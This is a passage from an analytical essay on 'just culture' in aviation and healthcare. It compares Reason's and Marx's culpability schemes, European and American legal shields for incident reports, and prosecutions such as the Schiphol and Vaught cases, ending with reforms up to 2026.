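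3. Was the person knowingly breaking safe operating procedures? If so, were those procedures available, workable, intelligible and correct? Breaking good procedures is a "possible reckless violation", while breaking bad ones is a "system-induced violation".
4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same? If not, did the person lack training or experience, or were they wrongly selected for the job? A failing of that kind makes the act a "system-induced error". Without one, it is a "possible negligent error".
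5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? Either way the error is blameless, but someone with a history may need training or advice about a different job.

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone in the same line of work with similar qualifications and experience, and asks whether the replacement would have behaved differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. Reason suggests also asking the person's peers whether they could be sure of not making the same mistake. If they could not, blame is inappropriate.

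A fair substitution test has to account for how things looked at the time. United's 1974 review of the Dulles approach chart was in effect a substitution test, but an unfair one, because it did not recreate the conditions in which the crew had misread the chart.

Someone can fail the substitution test and still deserve no blame. A technician's faulty wiring contributed significantly to the rail disaster at Clapham Junction in London. A properly trained colleague would not have wired the signals that way, but the technician was largely self-taught and had worked without adequate supervision. Reason treats this as an error the railway induced.

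For a slip, such as picking up the wrong object, the investigator asks whether the person was breaking a procedure at the time. If so, Reason considers the slip more culpable, because people should realise that breaking procedures makes errors more likely and more harmful.

The tree leaves a grey area between guilt and innocence. Reason regards sabotage and the dangerous use of drink or drugs as wholly unacceptable, and system-induced and blameless errors as free of blame. The grey area includes reckless violations, system-induced violations and negligent errors, which somebody has to judge carefully. Reason estimates from experience, not a count, that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, by Cromie, reproduces an adaptation of the tree for aircraft maintenance that has "90%" and "10%" printed on the chart, where they look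 much more like findings.

### Marx's four categories and the later three

David Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, brought the doctrine to American hospital executives. Marx, an aircraft engineer who had retrained as a lawyer, started with four overlapping labels:

- Human error is doing something other than what one should have done, and inadvertently causing or risking harm.
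- Negligence is failing to recognise a risk that one should have recognised.
- Recklessness is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- A knowing violation is breaking a rule on purpose, whatever the risk.

In one of Marx's scenarios, a phlebotomist draws blood early in the morning from a patient who is annoyed by the bright lights. To let the patient rest, the phlebotomist turns the lights off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, although the rules require labelling at the bedside. A nurse has left another patient's unlabelled tube nearby, and the phlebotomist labels that one too. The first patient later has a moderately severe reaction to the wrong blood. Marx counts this as human error, negligence and a knowing violation, but not recklessness, because the phlebotomist saw no significant risk in moving to the nurses' station.

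In another scenario, a technologist who dislikes the supervisor forges a colleague's initials to avoid asking the supervisor for a required second check on a unit of blood. The blood is correct and nobody is harmed, but Marx considers this the worst conduct in the primer because the technologist knew the risk and had no good reason to take it.

Marx objects to punishing every knowing violation because many are routine. At one American airline, more than half of maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation. Most of these violations followed habits that had developed among the workforce without anyone noticing how much they increased the risk. Some violations are right, as when a clinician has to break a rule to save a patient. The FAA's waiver for reports to NASA excludes deliberate violations, so it would not cover a pilot whose conduct resembled the phlebotomist's.

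Marx found negligence the hardest category. Most corporate disciplinary systems allowed punishment for it, and he quotes a commentary on American criminal law which argues that the threat of punishment gives people an extra reason to take care before they act. Marx thought experience in aviation and industrial safety favoured letting negligent employees report safely, but his primer describes large reductions in accidents without giving figures or isolating the effect of discipline.

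By 2007, when PSNet published *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, Marx had reduced the scheme to human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. At-risk behaviour is a choice that increases risk, made by someone who doesn't see the risk or mistakenly thinks it insignificant or justified. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, an article for hospitals, advises managers to console people who make errors, coach those who take unsafe shortcuts and consider disciplining the reckless. Coaching means discussing the risk and the reasons for the shortcut. It should not be the first step towards discipline, and managers should also remove whatever made the shortcut attractive.

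| What happened | Marx's 2001 labels | Later label and response |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor writes 100 mg instead of 10 mg | Human error and negligence | Human error: console |
| A phlebotomist labels tubes away from the bedside, seeing no real risk | Knowing violation | At-risk behaviour: coach |
| A technologist forges a colleague's initials to skip a safety check | Recklessness and knowing violation | Reckless behaviour: discipline |

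The biggest change is that the later scheme drops negligence. In 2001 a hospital could ask what a reasonable professional should have known, but under the later scheme it asks what this particular person perceived. That protects people who are careless but honest. It also makes the scheme harder to apply, because a manager needs evidence of someone's state of mind, and the main witness has every reason to say, "I didn't think it was dangerous." That will often be true, since experienced people are less likely to notice the risk in their own shortcuts, according to ECRI. An expert may therefore be treated more leniently than under the law of negligence.

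*Just culture*, from New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority, partly closes the gap by adding a category for people who repeatedly choose to depart from a rule or standard practice. They may face punishment as well as remedial action.

### The European definition

Just culture is also a legal term in Europe. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), on incident reporting in civil aviation, requires organisations to adopt internal just culture rules. Its definition of just culture protects front-line staff from punishment for acts "commensurate with their experience and training", but excludes "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". HindSight (2018), a magazine on air traffic safety, traces the wording to a 2005 report from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation.

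The regulation sets a different threshold for losing protection. A person loses it for wilful misconduct, or for a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. In the second case, the conduct must also cause foreseeable damage or seriously compromise safety.

The definition and the later threshold can treat the same act differently. A mechanic might knowingly use an unapproved tool because the approved one is missing and everyone else does the same. This is arguably a "wilful violation", which the definition excludes. But it is hardly a manifest disregard of an obvious risk, so the mechanic would probably keep the protection unless an authority called the act wilful misconduct. The definition resembles a rule about knowing violations, while most of the later threshold resembles Marx's test for recklessness.

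*A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a thesis from Lund University, concludes that it is unrealistic to expect a common European understanding of where acceptable behaviour ends. Two airlines in different countries could therefore both follow the regulation and still treat a mechanic differently for the same act.

### A nurse, a faulty scanner and the wrong drug

Suppose a hospital requires nurses to scan each drug before giving it. The ward's scanner fails about one time in five, and the nurses have got used to overriding the scan. One night a nurse overrides it without trying the scanner, picks up the wrong one of two similar vials and gives the drug to a patient, who recovers. The nurse is sober, has a clean record and thought the override was harmless.

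Under Reason's decision tree, the override was a knowing breach of procedure. If the scanner's frequent failures make the procedure unworkable, the breach is a system-induced violation. Picking up the wrong vial was a slip, but it happened during that breach, so it follows the same branch and never reaches the substitution test. In Marx's later scheme, a manager would console the nurse over the vial, coach them over the override and get the scanner fixed.

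Changing one fact at a time shows what each verdict depends on.

| Changed fact | Reason's tree | Marx's later scheme |
|---|---|---|
| None | System-induced violation | Console over the vial, coach over the override |
| The scanner fails, and the nurse uses the approved backup procedure but misreads the label | Blameless error, if a comparable nurse might have done the same | Console |
| The scanner is reliable and the nurse knows it | Possible reckless violation | Coach, if the nurse still thought the override harmless |
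| The nurse knows the override is seriously dangerous and uses it to finish early | System-induced violation | Punish |
| The nurse has been drinking | Substance abuse without mitigation | Punish |
| The patient dies | No change | No change |

The two schemes give different verdicts when the scanner is reliable or when the nurse knows the danger. Reason's verdict depends mainly on whether the procedure was good, while Marx's depends on what the nurse believed about the risk. Reason would surely not want to excuse a nurse who knowingly endangered a patient to get home early. That case falls in the grey area, where an investigator can consider motive, but none of the tree's questions cover it. In Marx's scheme, the nurse with a reliable scanner can avoid punishment by persuading a manager that the override seemed safe. Staff who are told only that their hospital follows "just culture" therefore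 don't know what to expect in either case.

The first row also depends on judging that the scanner makes the procedure unworkable. The scanner works four times out of five, so a strict manager could say that the nurse should at least have tried it, and could then classify the same facts as a possible reckless violation.

Neither scheme judges the error by what happened to the patient, which was a deliberate break with common practice. Marx describes a points system at Parkland Hospital in Dallas under which a nurse with more than 55 points for a medication error could face dismissal. The outcome added 5 points if the error did no harm and 70 if the patient died. A sober, careful nurse whose patient died could therefore lose the job over one slip, while an intoxicated nurse whose patient was unharmed might get only coaching.

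### Whether judges agree

A decision tree makes punishment predictable only if the people who use it reach similar verdicts. For a 2016 study of this question with Bott, Trinity College Dublin psychologist Cromie gave scenarios to aviation maintenance staff at one company. In one scenario, a junior technician uses an unapproved tool and damages a part, at a cost of $200,000. Staff chose a response on a five-step scale from no discipline to dismissal.

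The scenario then added more facts. The company had only one correct tool, and another unit was using it, so George would have had to wait an hour. Senior colleagues often used the unapproved tool. George's manager had left for a safety meeting after saying that the task had better be done by the time the meeting ended. That morning, George had also received a letter from a doctor who wanted further tests on a lump.

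Cromie concludes that the staff reasoned in line with just culture, but that their starting level of discipline varied by site, region, role and experience. North American staff were more punitive than European staff, and newer employees were more punitive than longer-serving ones. Operational staff were more punitive than managers. This is a problem for Reason's suggestion that a jury of peers should apply the substitution test, if the jury is meant to reassure the person under investigation. Cromie's slides are evidence that judges disagree, but they do not give the number of participants or the size of the differences.

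The starting point matters because investigators do not always wait for the mitigating facts. Cromie gives the example of the 2013 train crash at Santiago de Compostela in Spain. The driver was travelling at twice the speed limit while on the phone, and had reportedly boasted of driving fast. Four days after the crash, he faced 79 counts of homicide. Further facts made him look less reckless. The call came from a railway inspector, the speeds he had boasted of were normal on high-speed sections, and the railway had not installed equipment to limit the train's speed on the curve.

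In *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers*, Schuit and Scott (2021) used interviews and surveys at several airlines and found that pilots and managers differed in how they perceived decisions about culpability and where the line lay. Marx told PSNet that hospital staff gave radically different answers about a clinician who failed to wash their hands, depending on whether the clinician was a doctor or a nurse.

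Knowing the outcome also affects people who are trying to judge only the act. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of "appropriate" ratings for care fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary.

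Hindsight has a similar effect on judgements about precautions. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for protection against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who were told that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent not to pay for protection. A procedure designed to correct the bias made no significant difference.

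These experiments are a problem for the substitution test, which requires people to imagine events as they looked before anyone knew the outcome. A panel could judge the act before learning what happened to the patient, but this is hardly possible when everyone on the ward already knows. Near misses are easier to judge fairly because there is no injury to distract the panel.

### Who draws the line

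Sidney Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, argues that clearer criteria cannot solve the problem of separating error from recklessness. In his view, people create culpability afterwards by choosing one way to describe what happened, rather than discovering it in the act itself, so what matters most is who has the power to choose the description.

Dekker objects to several questions in Reason's tree. To ask whether somebody intended an action, an investigator must decide what counts as intent and who is qualified to prove it. People routinely and knowingly adapt procedures because written rules rarely fit real work exactly, and calling an adaptation a "violation" assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong. A "deficiency" in training may be normal for the industry. Legal definitions of negligence also depend on judgments about what is "reasonable" and "prudent".

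Dekker describes a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after operations. Prosecutors charged the surgeon with manslaughter. Dekker points out that the same deaths could be evidence of poor checks on foreign surgeons, a lack of regular skills tests, or a hospital that had given the surgeon medical students as assistants instead of regular junior staff. Each explanation leads to a different remedy, and punishment follows only from treating the deaths as a crime.

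Dekker makes a similar point about the European directive that preceded the 2014 regulation. The directive barred states from prosecuting people over what they reported, except in cases of gross negligence, but it left each state's courts to decide what counted as gross negligence.

The argument is persuasive about borderline cases such as the nurse's override, but weaker as a general claim, because people from very different backgrounds would presumably agree about a nurse who was drunk. Dekker accepts that people can judge culpability and objects mainly to guidance that treats a clear line as sufficient. If he is right, organisations should pay at least as much attention to who sits on the panel as to the wording of the decision tree. The airlines' event review committees are one way to do this, though the FAA's inspector still settles disagreements about possible violations. A hospital's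 decision also does not bind prosecutors, who charged the American nurse RaDonda Vaught after a fatal drug mix-up.

### The restorative alternative and Mersey Care

Dekker later developed restorative just culture, which starts from the harm done instead of the rule broken. Patient Safety Learning lists its three questions: who is hurt, what do they need, and whose obligation is it to meet that need? The people affected work out the answers together.

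In the nurse's case, the patient needs treatment, an explanation and probably an apology, which the hospital and the nurse both owe. The nurse may be badly shaken and need support from colleagues and managers. Other patients need protection from the same mistake, so the hospital is obliged to repair the scanner. All of this can happen before anyone decides whether the override was a system-induced violation. But if the nurse had been drinking, the hospital would still have to decide whether the nurse could safely return to work, and the three questions provide no threshold for that.

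The best-known trial is at Mersey Care, a public community and mental health trust in the Liverpool area, which adopted the approach in 2016. According to Northumbria University, disciplinary investigations fell by 85 per cent and suspensions by 95 per cent while the workforce grew by 135 per cent. If those figures refer to total numbers, investigations per employee fell by about 94 per cent. The university also reports better scores for staff engagement and safety culture in the national staff survey.

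Kaur, De Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, estimated the economic benefit at about £2.5 million, or roughly 1 per cent of the trust's total costs. They interviewed staff, collected data on costs, suspensions and absence, and attributed half of the savings they found to the new approach. They call this share conservative, but it is an assumption. If the approach had caused only a tenth of the savings, the benefit would have been about £500,000.

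Like the drop in disciplinary hearings at one of the railways, the fall in investigations shows that the trust carried out its policy, but not that care became safer. The trust's workforce also more than doubled and probably absorbed staff from elsewhere, so the figures compare two rather different organisations. To find an effect on safety, researchers would need to measure harm to patients and compare the trust with similar ones that had kept their old disciplinary rules.

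The evaluators were not independent either. Dekker and two members of the trust's staff, one of them its director of workforce, helped write the study by Kaur and colleagues. NHS England (2021) describes the trust as working with Dekker on a study "highlighting the economic case", and Northumbria University runs courses on the approach with the trust. In a later chapter, de Boer, who also worked on the Mersey Care study, and Kaptein call the evidence of economic benefits anecdotal.

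### The case for individual accountability

Some doctors think that patient safety has gone too far in excusing individuals. Robert Wachter, an American physician, raised this concern in the 2007 interview with Marx when he asked how a hospital should treat a surgeon who refuses to perform a time-out, the pause before an operation to confirm the patient and procedure. He and Peter Pronovost made the full argument in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009). If good evidence supports a safety practice, and a hospital has trained its staff and removed the obstacles to following it, they would penalise clinicians who persistently ignore it, for instance by temporarily suspending their right to treat patients.

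Hand washing is a strong case for going beyond coaching. Marx estimated that doctors on their rounds followed the official standard only about half the time. A doctor who repeatedly walks past a working dispenser has not made a slip, and the patients who catch infections have no say. If coaching has failed, it is hard to see why a hospital should rely on more of it.

Marx replied in the interview that the doctor's behaviour reflects what the hospital has tolerated. Everyone would condemn a surgeon who broke the sterile field in an operating theatre, but nobody even coaches the doctor on the ward. Marx thinks a hospital can declare that skipping a time-out is reckless, as long as it explains the risk and then enforces the rule against everyone. If it announces a strict rule and ignores breaches, staff will soon return to the old habit. Marx's position is closer to Wachter and Pronovost's than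 the labels suggest, since all three would allow punishment once a hospital has made its expectations clear.

ECRI's article is more cautious, warning that hospitals often label knowing violations reckless when the person was working around a broken system, and that they reward the same shortcuts when nothing goes wrong. A nurse who copes with six new admissions in a shift may be admired for speed that depended on skipping checks. Dekker's question also applies here, because if people excuse doctors more readily than nurses for the same lapse, a tougher policy could punish mainly nurses.

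The case for penalties is strongest when a hospital can observe the behaviour directly. An observer can count how often doctors wash their hands, so the hospital doesn't rely on them to report their own lapses and loses little information by punishing them. The case is much weaker for shortcuts that come to light only when somebody reports an error. Marx asks whether the phlebotomist would have admitted labelling the tubes at the nurses' station if a knowing violation could lead to discipline. The phlebotomist might instead have claimed to have followed the procedure and to have no idea how the blood was mislabelled.

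## Where courts and disclosure laws limit the promise

A hospital's promise to coach a nurse after an honest mistake binds only the hospital, so the nurse can still end up in court even if the hospital keeps it. A prosecutor enforces the criminal law for the state, a licensing board has its own duty to protect the public, and an injured patient has a claim that nobody else can waive. If a public body holds an incident report, anyone can ask for it under freedom-of-information law unless a statute exempts it.

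RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, Tennessee, faced several of these authorities in turn. In December 2017 she meant to give a patient, Charlene Murphey, a sedative, but she overrode the medicine cabinet's normal controls, took out a paralysing drug and gave her that instead. Murphey died. Vaught promptly reported the error, as her hospital required, and the hospital dismissed her eight days later, according to *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, a study of nurses' reactions to the case. The state health department at first decided not to discipline her. But an anonymous tip had brought in federal inspectors, prosecutors charged her in early 2019, and the state nursing board revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge imposed three years' probation.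 A more forgiving hospital could have let her keep her job, but it could not have prevented the federal inspection, the prosecution or the loss of her licence.

### Three legal shields

Only legislation or a court ruling can bind everyone who might want to use an incident report. Three well-known protections differ in what information they keep from prosecutors.

| | US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | EU Regulation 376/2014, as Dutch prosecutors apply it | US military safety inquiries |
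|---|---|---|---|
| May a prosecutor use the report against its author? | Only if a judge finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and has no reasonable substitute | No, if reporting was compulsory | No, if the witness spoke under a promise of confidentiality |
| May a prosecutor use other evidence? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the shield waive the penalty? | No | Yes, for an honest mistake known only from a report | No |
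| Can the public obtain the report? | No | No | Only the parts that are not privileged |

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, an American hospital sends its staff's reports to a patient safety organisation, a third party listed by the federal government. The reports and the analysis of them become privileged, which means that civil courts, licensing boards and people making freedom-of-information requests cannot normally obtain or use them. There is a narrow exception for criminal cases. The hospital may not punish someone for reporting in good faith, but it may still punish them for the mistake. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or anything the hospital keeps separately.

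State courts have narrowed the protection that the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act gives incident reports. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court refused to protect a hospital's incident report about a patient who had died after surgery, because state rules already required hospitals to produce such reports. Two years later, the court softened this position for hospitals that meet their state duties through other documents. In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of "adverse medical incidents", and in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017) the state's Supreme Court held that the federal Act did not override it. The same form may therefore be protected in one state but not in another, and the nurse filling it in probably doesn't know whether it is protected.

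In European aviation, Regulation 376/2014 requires states not to bring proceedings over unintended violations that they know about only because someone reported them. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or the severe kind of negligence described in the previous section, and it leaves room for national criminal law. *Safety Culture*, a presentation by two officials of the Swiss aviation regulator (Keusch and Dubach, 2024), calls these reservations far-reaching.

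Much therefore depends on what each country's prosecutors do. Under the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Instruction on the investigation and prosecution of civil aviation occurrences* (2020), an office in the transport inspectorate receives the reports and forwards only those that suggest intent or gross negligence. Prosecutors may use a forwarded report as a lead, but not as evidence against the person who had to file it, since the European Court of Human Rights has held that a state may not convict people on statements it forced them to make. They may use it as evidence against others, so a controller's report could help to convict a pilot.

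The Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) describes a private pilot who flew a Piper Malibu close to a glider airfield and swerved to avoid a climbing glider. The glider's occupants went to the police, and the pilot accepted a settlement of €1,000. Under the instruction's rule about knowing "only" from a report, a report from the pilot would not have ruled out that settlement, because the authorities also had the occupants' complaint.

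Even the prosecutors' own promise is not final, because someone harmed by an event can ask a Dutch court to order a prosecution that the prosecutor has declined to bring. This happened after a military Hercules crashed at Eindhoven, according to *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009), a thesis by a former aviation police officer who had moved to Dutch air traffic control.

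The US Air Force runs two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality and uses what they say only to prevent another accident. A separate legal board collects evidence for the public, for lawsuits and for discipline, and must interview the witnesses again without that promise. A mechanic can therefore tell the safety board about a skipped check without the legal board receiving that statement, but the legal board can still look for evidence of the skipped check in the maintenance log.

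In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a survivor of a bomber crash sought the safety report for a lawsuit against the propeller maker. A federal appeals court protected the witnesses' confidential statements and the investigators' deliberations, but ordered the release of factual findings by the mechanics who had examined the propellers, as long as this would not reveal the confidential material. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could not use a freedom-of-information request to get around this protection. Holding two inquiries is the neatest of the three arrangements, but it is expensive, and a hospital ward that handles dozens of medication errors a month could hardly do it for each one.

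### The Schiphol prosecution

The best evidence that a prosecution can suppress reports comes from Amsterdam. On 10 December 1998, in fog, a trainee controller at Schiphol airport cleared a Delta Boeing 767 for take-off while a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. The Delta crew saw the other aircraft and stopped. *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, a case summary for aviation safety staff, reports that an assistant controller with no ground-radar screen had misjudged the tow's position, that new buttons for the lights that hold traffic short of the runway had ambiguous labels, and that the trainee's coach was also supervising the tower. The controllers' employer, Air Traffic Control the Netherlands (LVNL), made 23 recommendations, all about the system rather than the three individuals.

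A prosecutor charged the trainee, the coach and the assistant with providing air traffic control in a dangerous manner. In August 2001 a court fined the trainee and the coach about $450 and acquitted the assistant. Both sides appealed, and in November 2002 a higher court found all three guilty but imposed no penalty. It accepted that the tower's equipment had been less than ideal.

Controllers' incident reports fell by half during the proceedings, according to the case summary. Moxon, in Flight International, gives the same figure and quotes LVNL's head as saying, "We are still suffering because of it." The prosecution service describes a similar fall, but in reports of serious incidents, and recalls controllers saying they were not going to write themselves a ticket.

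These are counts of actual reports, which makes them more valuable than any survey, but they leave some doubt about cause. Houtman's chart shows the dip in 2001, in both severe and less severe incidents, and Houtman attributes it to the sentencing. LVNL (2024), in a submission on good practice, puts the fall after the convictions of 2002. If the chart is right, the fall came before the final verdict, and the charges or the first trial had already frightened people. Some of the fall might reflect fewer incidents, since LVNL was fixing the tower, but it is hard to believe that better buttons there halved the number of incidents across the country's air traffic control.

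The effect may not be general. Houtman also asked two Dutch airlines whether reporting had fallen as a result of judicial investigations after accidents, one of which led to a prosecution. Neither had seen a drop, though one had been running a campaign to encourage reports, which could have hidden it. Houtman suggests that alarm may spread faster among controllers because they talk to many colleagues during a shift, while a pilot works with the same one throughout. LVNL calls its case one of the few on record among air traffic control organisations.

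In the thesis's 57 interviews, pilots and controllers said they reported incidents that the recorders would reveal anyway, as the decision model predicts. They gave fear of the courts as one reason for staying silent, but seldom mentioned it first. Some knew too little about the legal risk to fear it. One pilot of 28 said that after a fatal collision she would admit to the police that she had not seen the other aircraft. She was appalled to learn that they might arrest her for involuntary manslaughter.

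### Three Swiss near misses

Swiss prosecutors have brought cases against air traffic controllers over three near misses, but only one case ended in a final conviction. In the first, a controller at Zurich, Fabian Hummel, cleared two aircraft to take off on crossing runways on 15 March 2011, and one of them stopped in time. Hummel had reported the incident himself, according to Airscope's *Conviction of air traffic controller endangers safety culture*. The prosecutor used the accident investigators' published report to bring charges, according to *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023). A district court acquitted him in 2016, a higher court convicted him in 2018, and the Federal Supreme Court overturned that conviction in 2019. He did not work again as a fully qualified tower controller until the end of 2021.

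Staying silent would not have protected Hummel, because journalists were asking for interviews before anyone had filed the incident report. But other controllers could see that helping safety investigators might give a prosecutor a case, even one the courts would eventually throw out.

A second case, from 2012, also ended in acquittal. In the third, from April 2013, a Ryanair pilot asked to climb without giving a call sign, and the controller gave permission to the wrong Ryanair aircraft. The aircraft whose pilot had asked climbed anyway and came within 1.5 kilometres horizontally and 198 metres vertically of a TAP Airbus. In June 2019 the Federal Supreme Court confirmed the controller's conviction for negligently disrupting public transport. The sentence was a suspended penalty of 18,000 francs (60 daily units of 300). The Ryanair pilot had already received a penalty order in 2017.

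VISCHER's *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019), a law firm's commentary, objects that the trial court relied solely on the safety investigators' analysis to assess the danger of a collision. Those investigators do not decide guilt, and witnesses who help them may in effect incriminate themselves. A Swiss ordinance already says that criminal courts may use what a person told safety investigators only with that person's consent, according to BAZL's *Änderung des Luftfahrtgesetzes* (2024), a report by the country's aviation regulator. But this rule covers the interview, and it offers little protection if the published report contains everything a prosecutor needs.

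The typical Swiss reporter faces much less danger than these cases suggest. The regulator receives about 10,500 reports a year, and at most 0.5 per cent, or about 50, lead to its own administrative or penal proceedings, according to Keusch (2022). Keusch and Dubach nevertheless say that weak protection and a lack of trust lead to too few reports, with too little detail. They may be right, but they give no figures from before and after the convictions.

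### Doctors and nurses after a conviction

The equivalent case in England was Hadiza Bawa-Garba's. In February 2011, as a trainee children's doctor in Leicester, she failed to recognise how ill six-year-old Jack Adcock was, and he died of sepsis. She had recently returned from maternity leave and was covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure had delayed his test results. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015. A professional tribunal suspended her for a year, but the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, thought this too lenient and took the case to the High Court, which struck her off the medical register in January 2018. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August, ruling that the tribunal had been entitled to take the hospital's failings into account.

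Many doctors believed that the prosecution had used the notes Bawa-Garba wrote for her training, reflecting on her mistakes. Her defence organisation said that this training record was not part of the evidence before the jury. The belief still mattered, because doctors decide what to write down based on what they think might happen to it. A government review in 2018 recommended removing regulators' power to demand such notes, but it did not propose keeping them from the courts.

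The evidence on health care workers' reactions is much weaker than the Dutch figures. The nurses' study already mentioned is qualitative, so it can describe fear but can't measure a change in the number of reports. Paradiso (2022), a nursing academic, writes in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* that nurses feared individual blame for system failures even before the Vaught verdict, and that managers now had to restore lost trust. Her judgement is plausible, but a nurse who tells a researcher that she will report less may go on reporting because her employer requires it or she thinks she owes it to her patients.

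### The case for courts

Prosecutors can be an obstacle to incident reporting, but they also have a legitimate role. *Drawing the Line*, Hudson's paper for the Dutch parliament, argues for broad immunity but accepts that a prosecutor also represents those who have suffered and makes sure that the public learns what happened. Bereaved parents did not agree to any bargain between a hospital and its staff. William Voss of the Flight Safety Foundation wanted strong protection for safety information, but he told AeroSafety World that "we can't put ourselves ahead of justice".

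A related objection concerns equality before the law. If a lorry driver can be prosecuted for a moment of inattention that endangers others, it is not obvious why a controller should avoid prosecution by filing a report. Keusch and Dubach list this among the main legal difficulties for reform in Switzerland, along with prosecutors' general duty to pursue offences they know about.

Secrecy can also protect an organisation more than the people who work for it. In Nashville, the hospital did not tell state or federal regulators what had killed Murphey, and the regulators learned it from the tip. At Schiphol, the prosecutor, Astrid Nienhuis, thought the case was necessary because LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts out. Courts can also convict managers. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four people at the air traffic control company Skyguide, three of them managers, over the Überlingen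 collision, which killed 71 people, according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007).

Überlingen looks like an exception. Houtman argues that prosecutors usually pursue front-line staff because criminal law is written for individuals and front-line breaches are easiest to prove. LVNL complained that the prosecutor should have charged the organisation, which had trained the controllers and installed the buttons. Prosecutors in Nashville charged the nurse but not the hospital. A criminal trial also determines whether the defendant did what the charge alleges, which is a much narrower question than why a patient died, so victims who want the whole truth may learn less than they expect.

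Separating the facts from the analysis is a better answer to their claim. England has required hospitals since 2014 to tell patients when a serious safety incident has harmed them, and to apologise. Since 2023 a national investigation body for health care has been able to keep witnesses' accounts confidential, unless the High Court orders otherwise. A patient can then learn that a nurse gave the wrong drug, while the nurse's private account of why stays with the investigators. The American court drew a similar line in *Machin*. This separation will satisfy patients only if somebody outside the hospital can check that the hospital has not hidden facts among the protected papers. Graff Zivin and Pfaff raised that worry about error reports.

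Freedom-of-information law raises the same problem for the general public. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, the Dutch broadcaster RTL asked its government for information about safety reports on Ukrainian airspace. In January 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Regulation 376/2014 gave neither the public nor the media a right to such information. That protects the people who reported, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what a government knew. The Swiss government proposed a similar restriction, and a small party responded to the consultation. Its response, Piratenpartei's *Vernehmlassung Luftfahrtgesetz* (2024), objected that people would still have a reason to withhold information because the regulator could act against them too. This is a fair point about motive, but removing one of two reasons for silence can still help.

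Non-punitive reporting does not require total secrecy. Since 2014, LVNL has published incidents on its website within five working days, while withholding voice recordings and anything that would identify a controller, according to its *Publication of occurrence on 18 January 2020*.

### Reforms up to 2026

The Dutch reformed their system after the Schiphol case. Since 2007, prosecutors have needed a judge's permission to obtain data from an airline's or LVNL's internal safety investigation after a compulsory report. Prosecutors, the reporting office and the industry meet four times a year to discuss borderline cases, and LVNL now calls the prosecutor itself after a serious incident. By 2024 there had been no prosecution in civil commercial aviation for over ten years. LVNL says its reporting culture is now excellent, but it is assessing its own scheme and gives no figures. The prosecution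 service attributes the change to mutual trust, while Nienhuis regards the original case as the start of the change. Both may be true, since the prosecution damaged reporting but also forced the two sides to talk.

Kentucky took a different approach in 2024, two years after the Vaught verdict. Its House Bill 159 gives health care workers immunity from criminal prosecution for harm they cause while providing care, except in cases of gross negligence or of wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct. The immunity does not depend on reporting. In the decision model, it removes the criminal part of the penalty for honest mistakes, which makes reporting less dangerous but does not reward it. Patients can still sue workers, and licensing boards can still discipline them.

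Kentucky's immunity law might not have protected Vaught. The Tennessee jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of the lesser charge of criminal negligence, which Tennessee defines as a gross departure from ordinary care. A Kentucky prosecutor could argue that this is gross negligence, which the immunity doesn't cover. As with the decision trees, the protection depends on how "gross" is interpreted, which makes it hard to predict.

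Switzerland is still changing its law. The government's bill would write just culture into the Aviation Act and make federal prosecutors responsible for aviation accidents and serious incidents, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss airports and airlines green lighted for facial recognition*. A federal government draft would also stop the regulator from using incriminating reports to suspend or restrict a licence as a warning, except in serious cases. Under the plans Keusch and Dubach described in 2024, prosecutors would drop Aviation Act cases they knew about only from a timely report, unless the conduct was deliberate or grossly negligent. The offence used against the controllers would also no longer apply in the same way to people whose fault was minor and who had helped the accident investigation.

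Switzerland's lower house, the National Council, passed the bill amending the Aviation Act by 130 votes to 60 on 18 June 2026, according to AeCS's *LFG Amendment Passed by a Clear Majority in the National Council* (2026). The upper house's committee had finished its work on the bill by 19 August, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Luftfahrtgesetz. Änderung*. The 2024 plans offered no special protection from other criminal charges, such as negligently causing bodily harm. A controller who reported a near miss would therefore be much safer from prosecution than before, but one whose similar mistake had injured a passenger could still be prosecuted.

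## Whether blame hides errors in hospitals and workplaces

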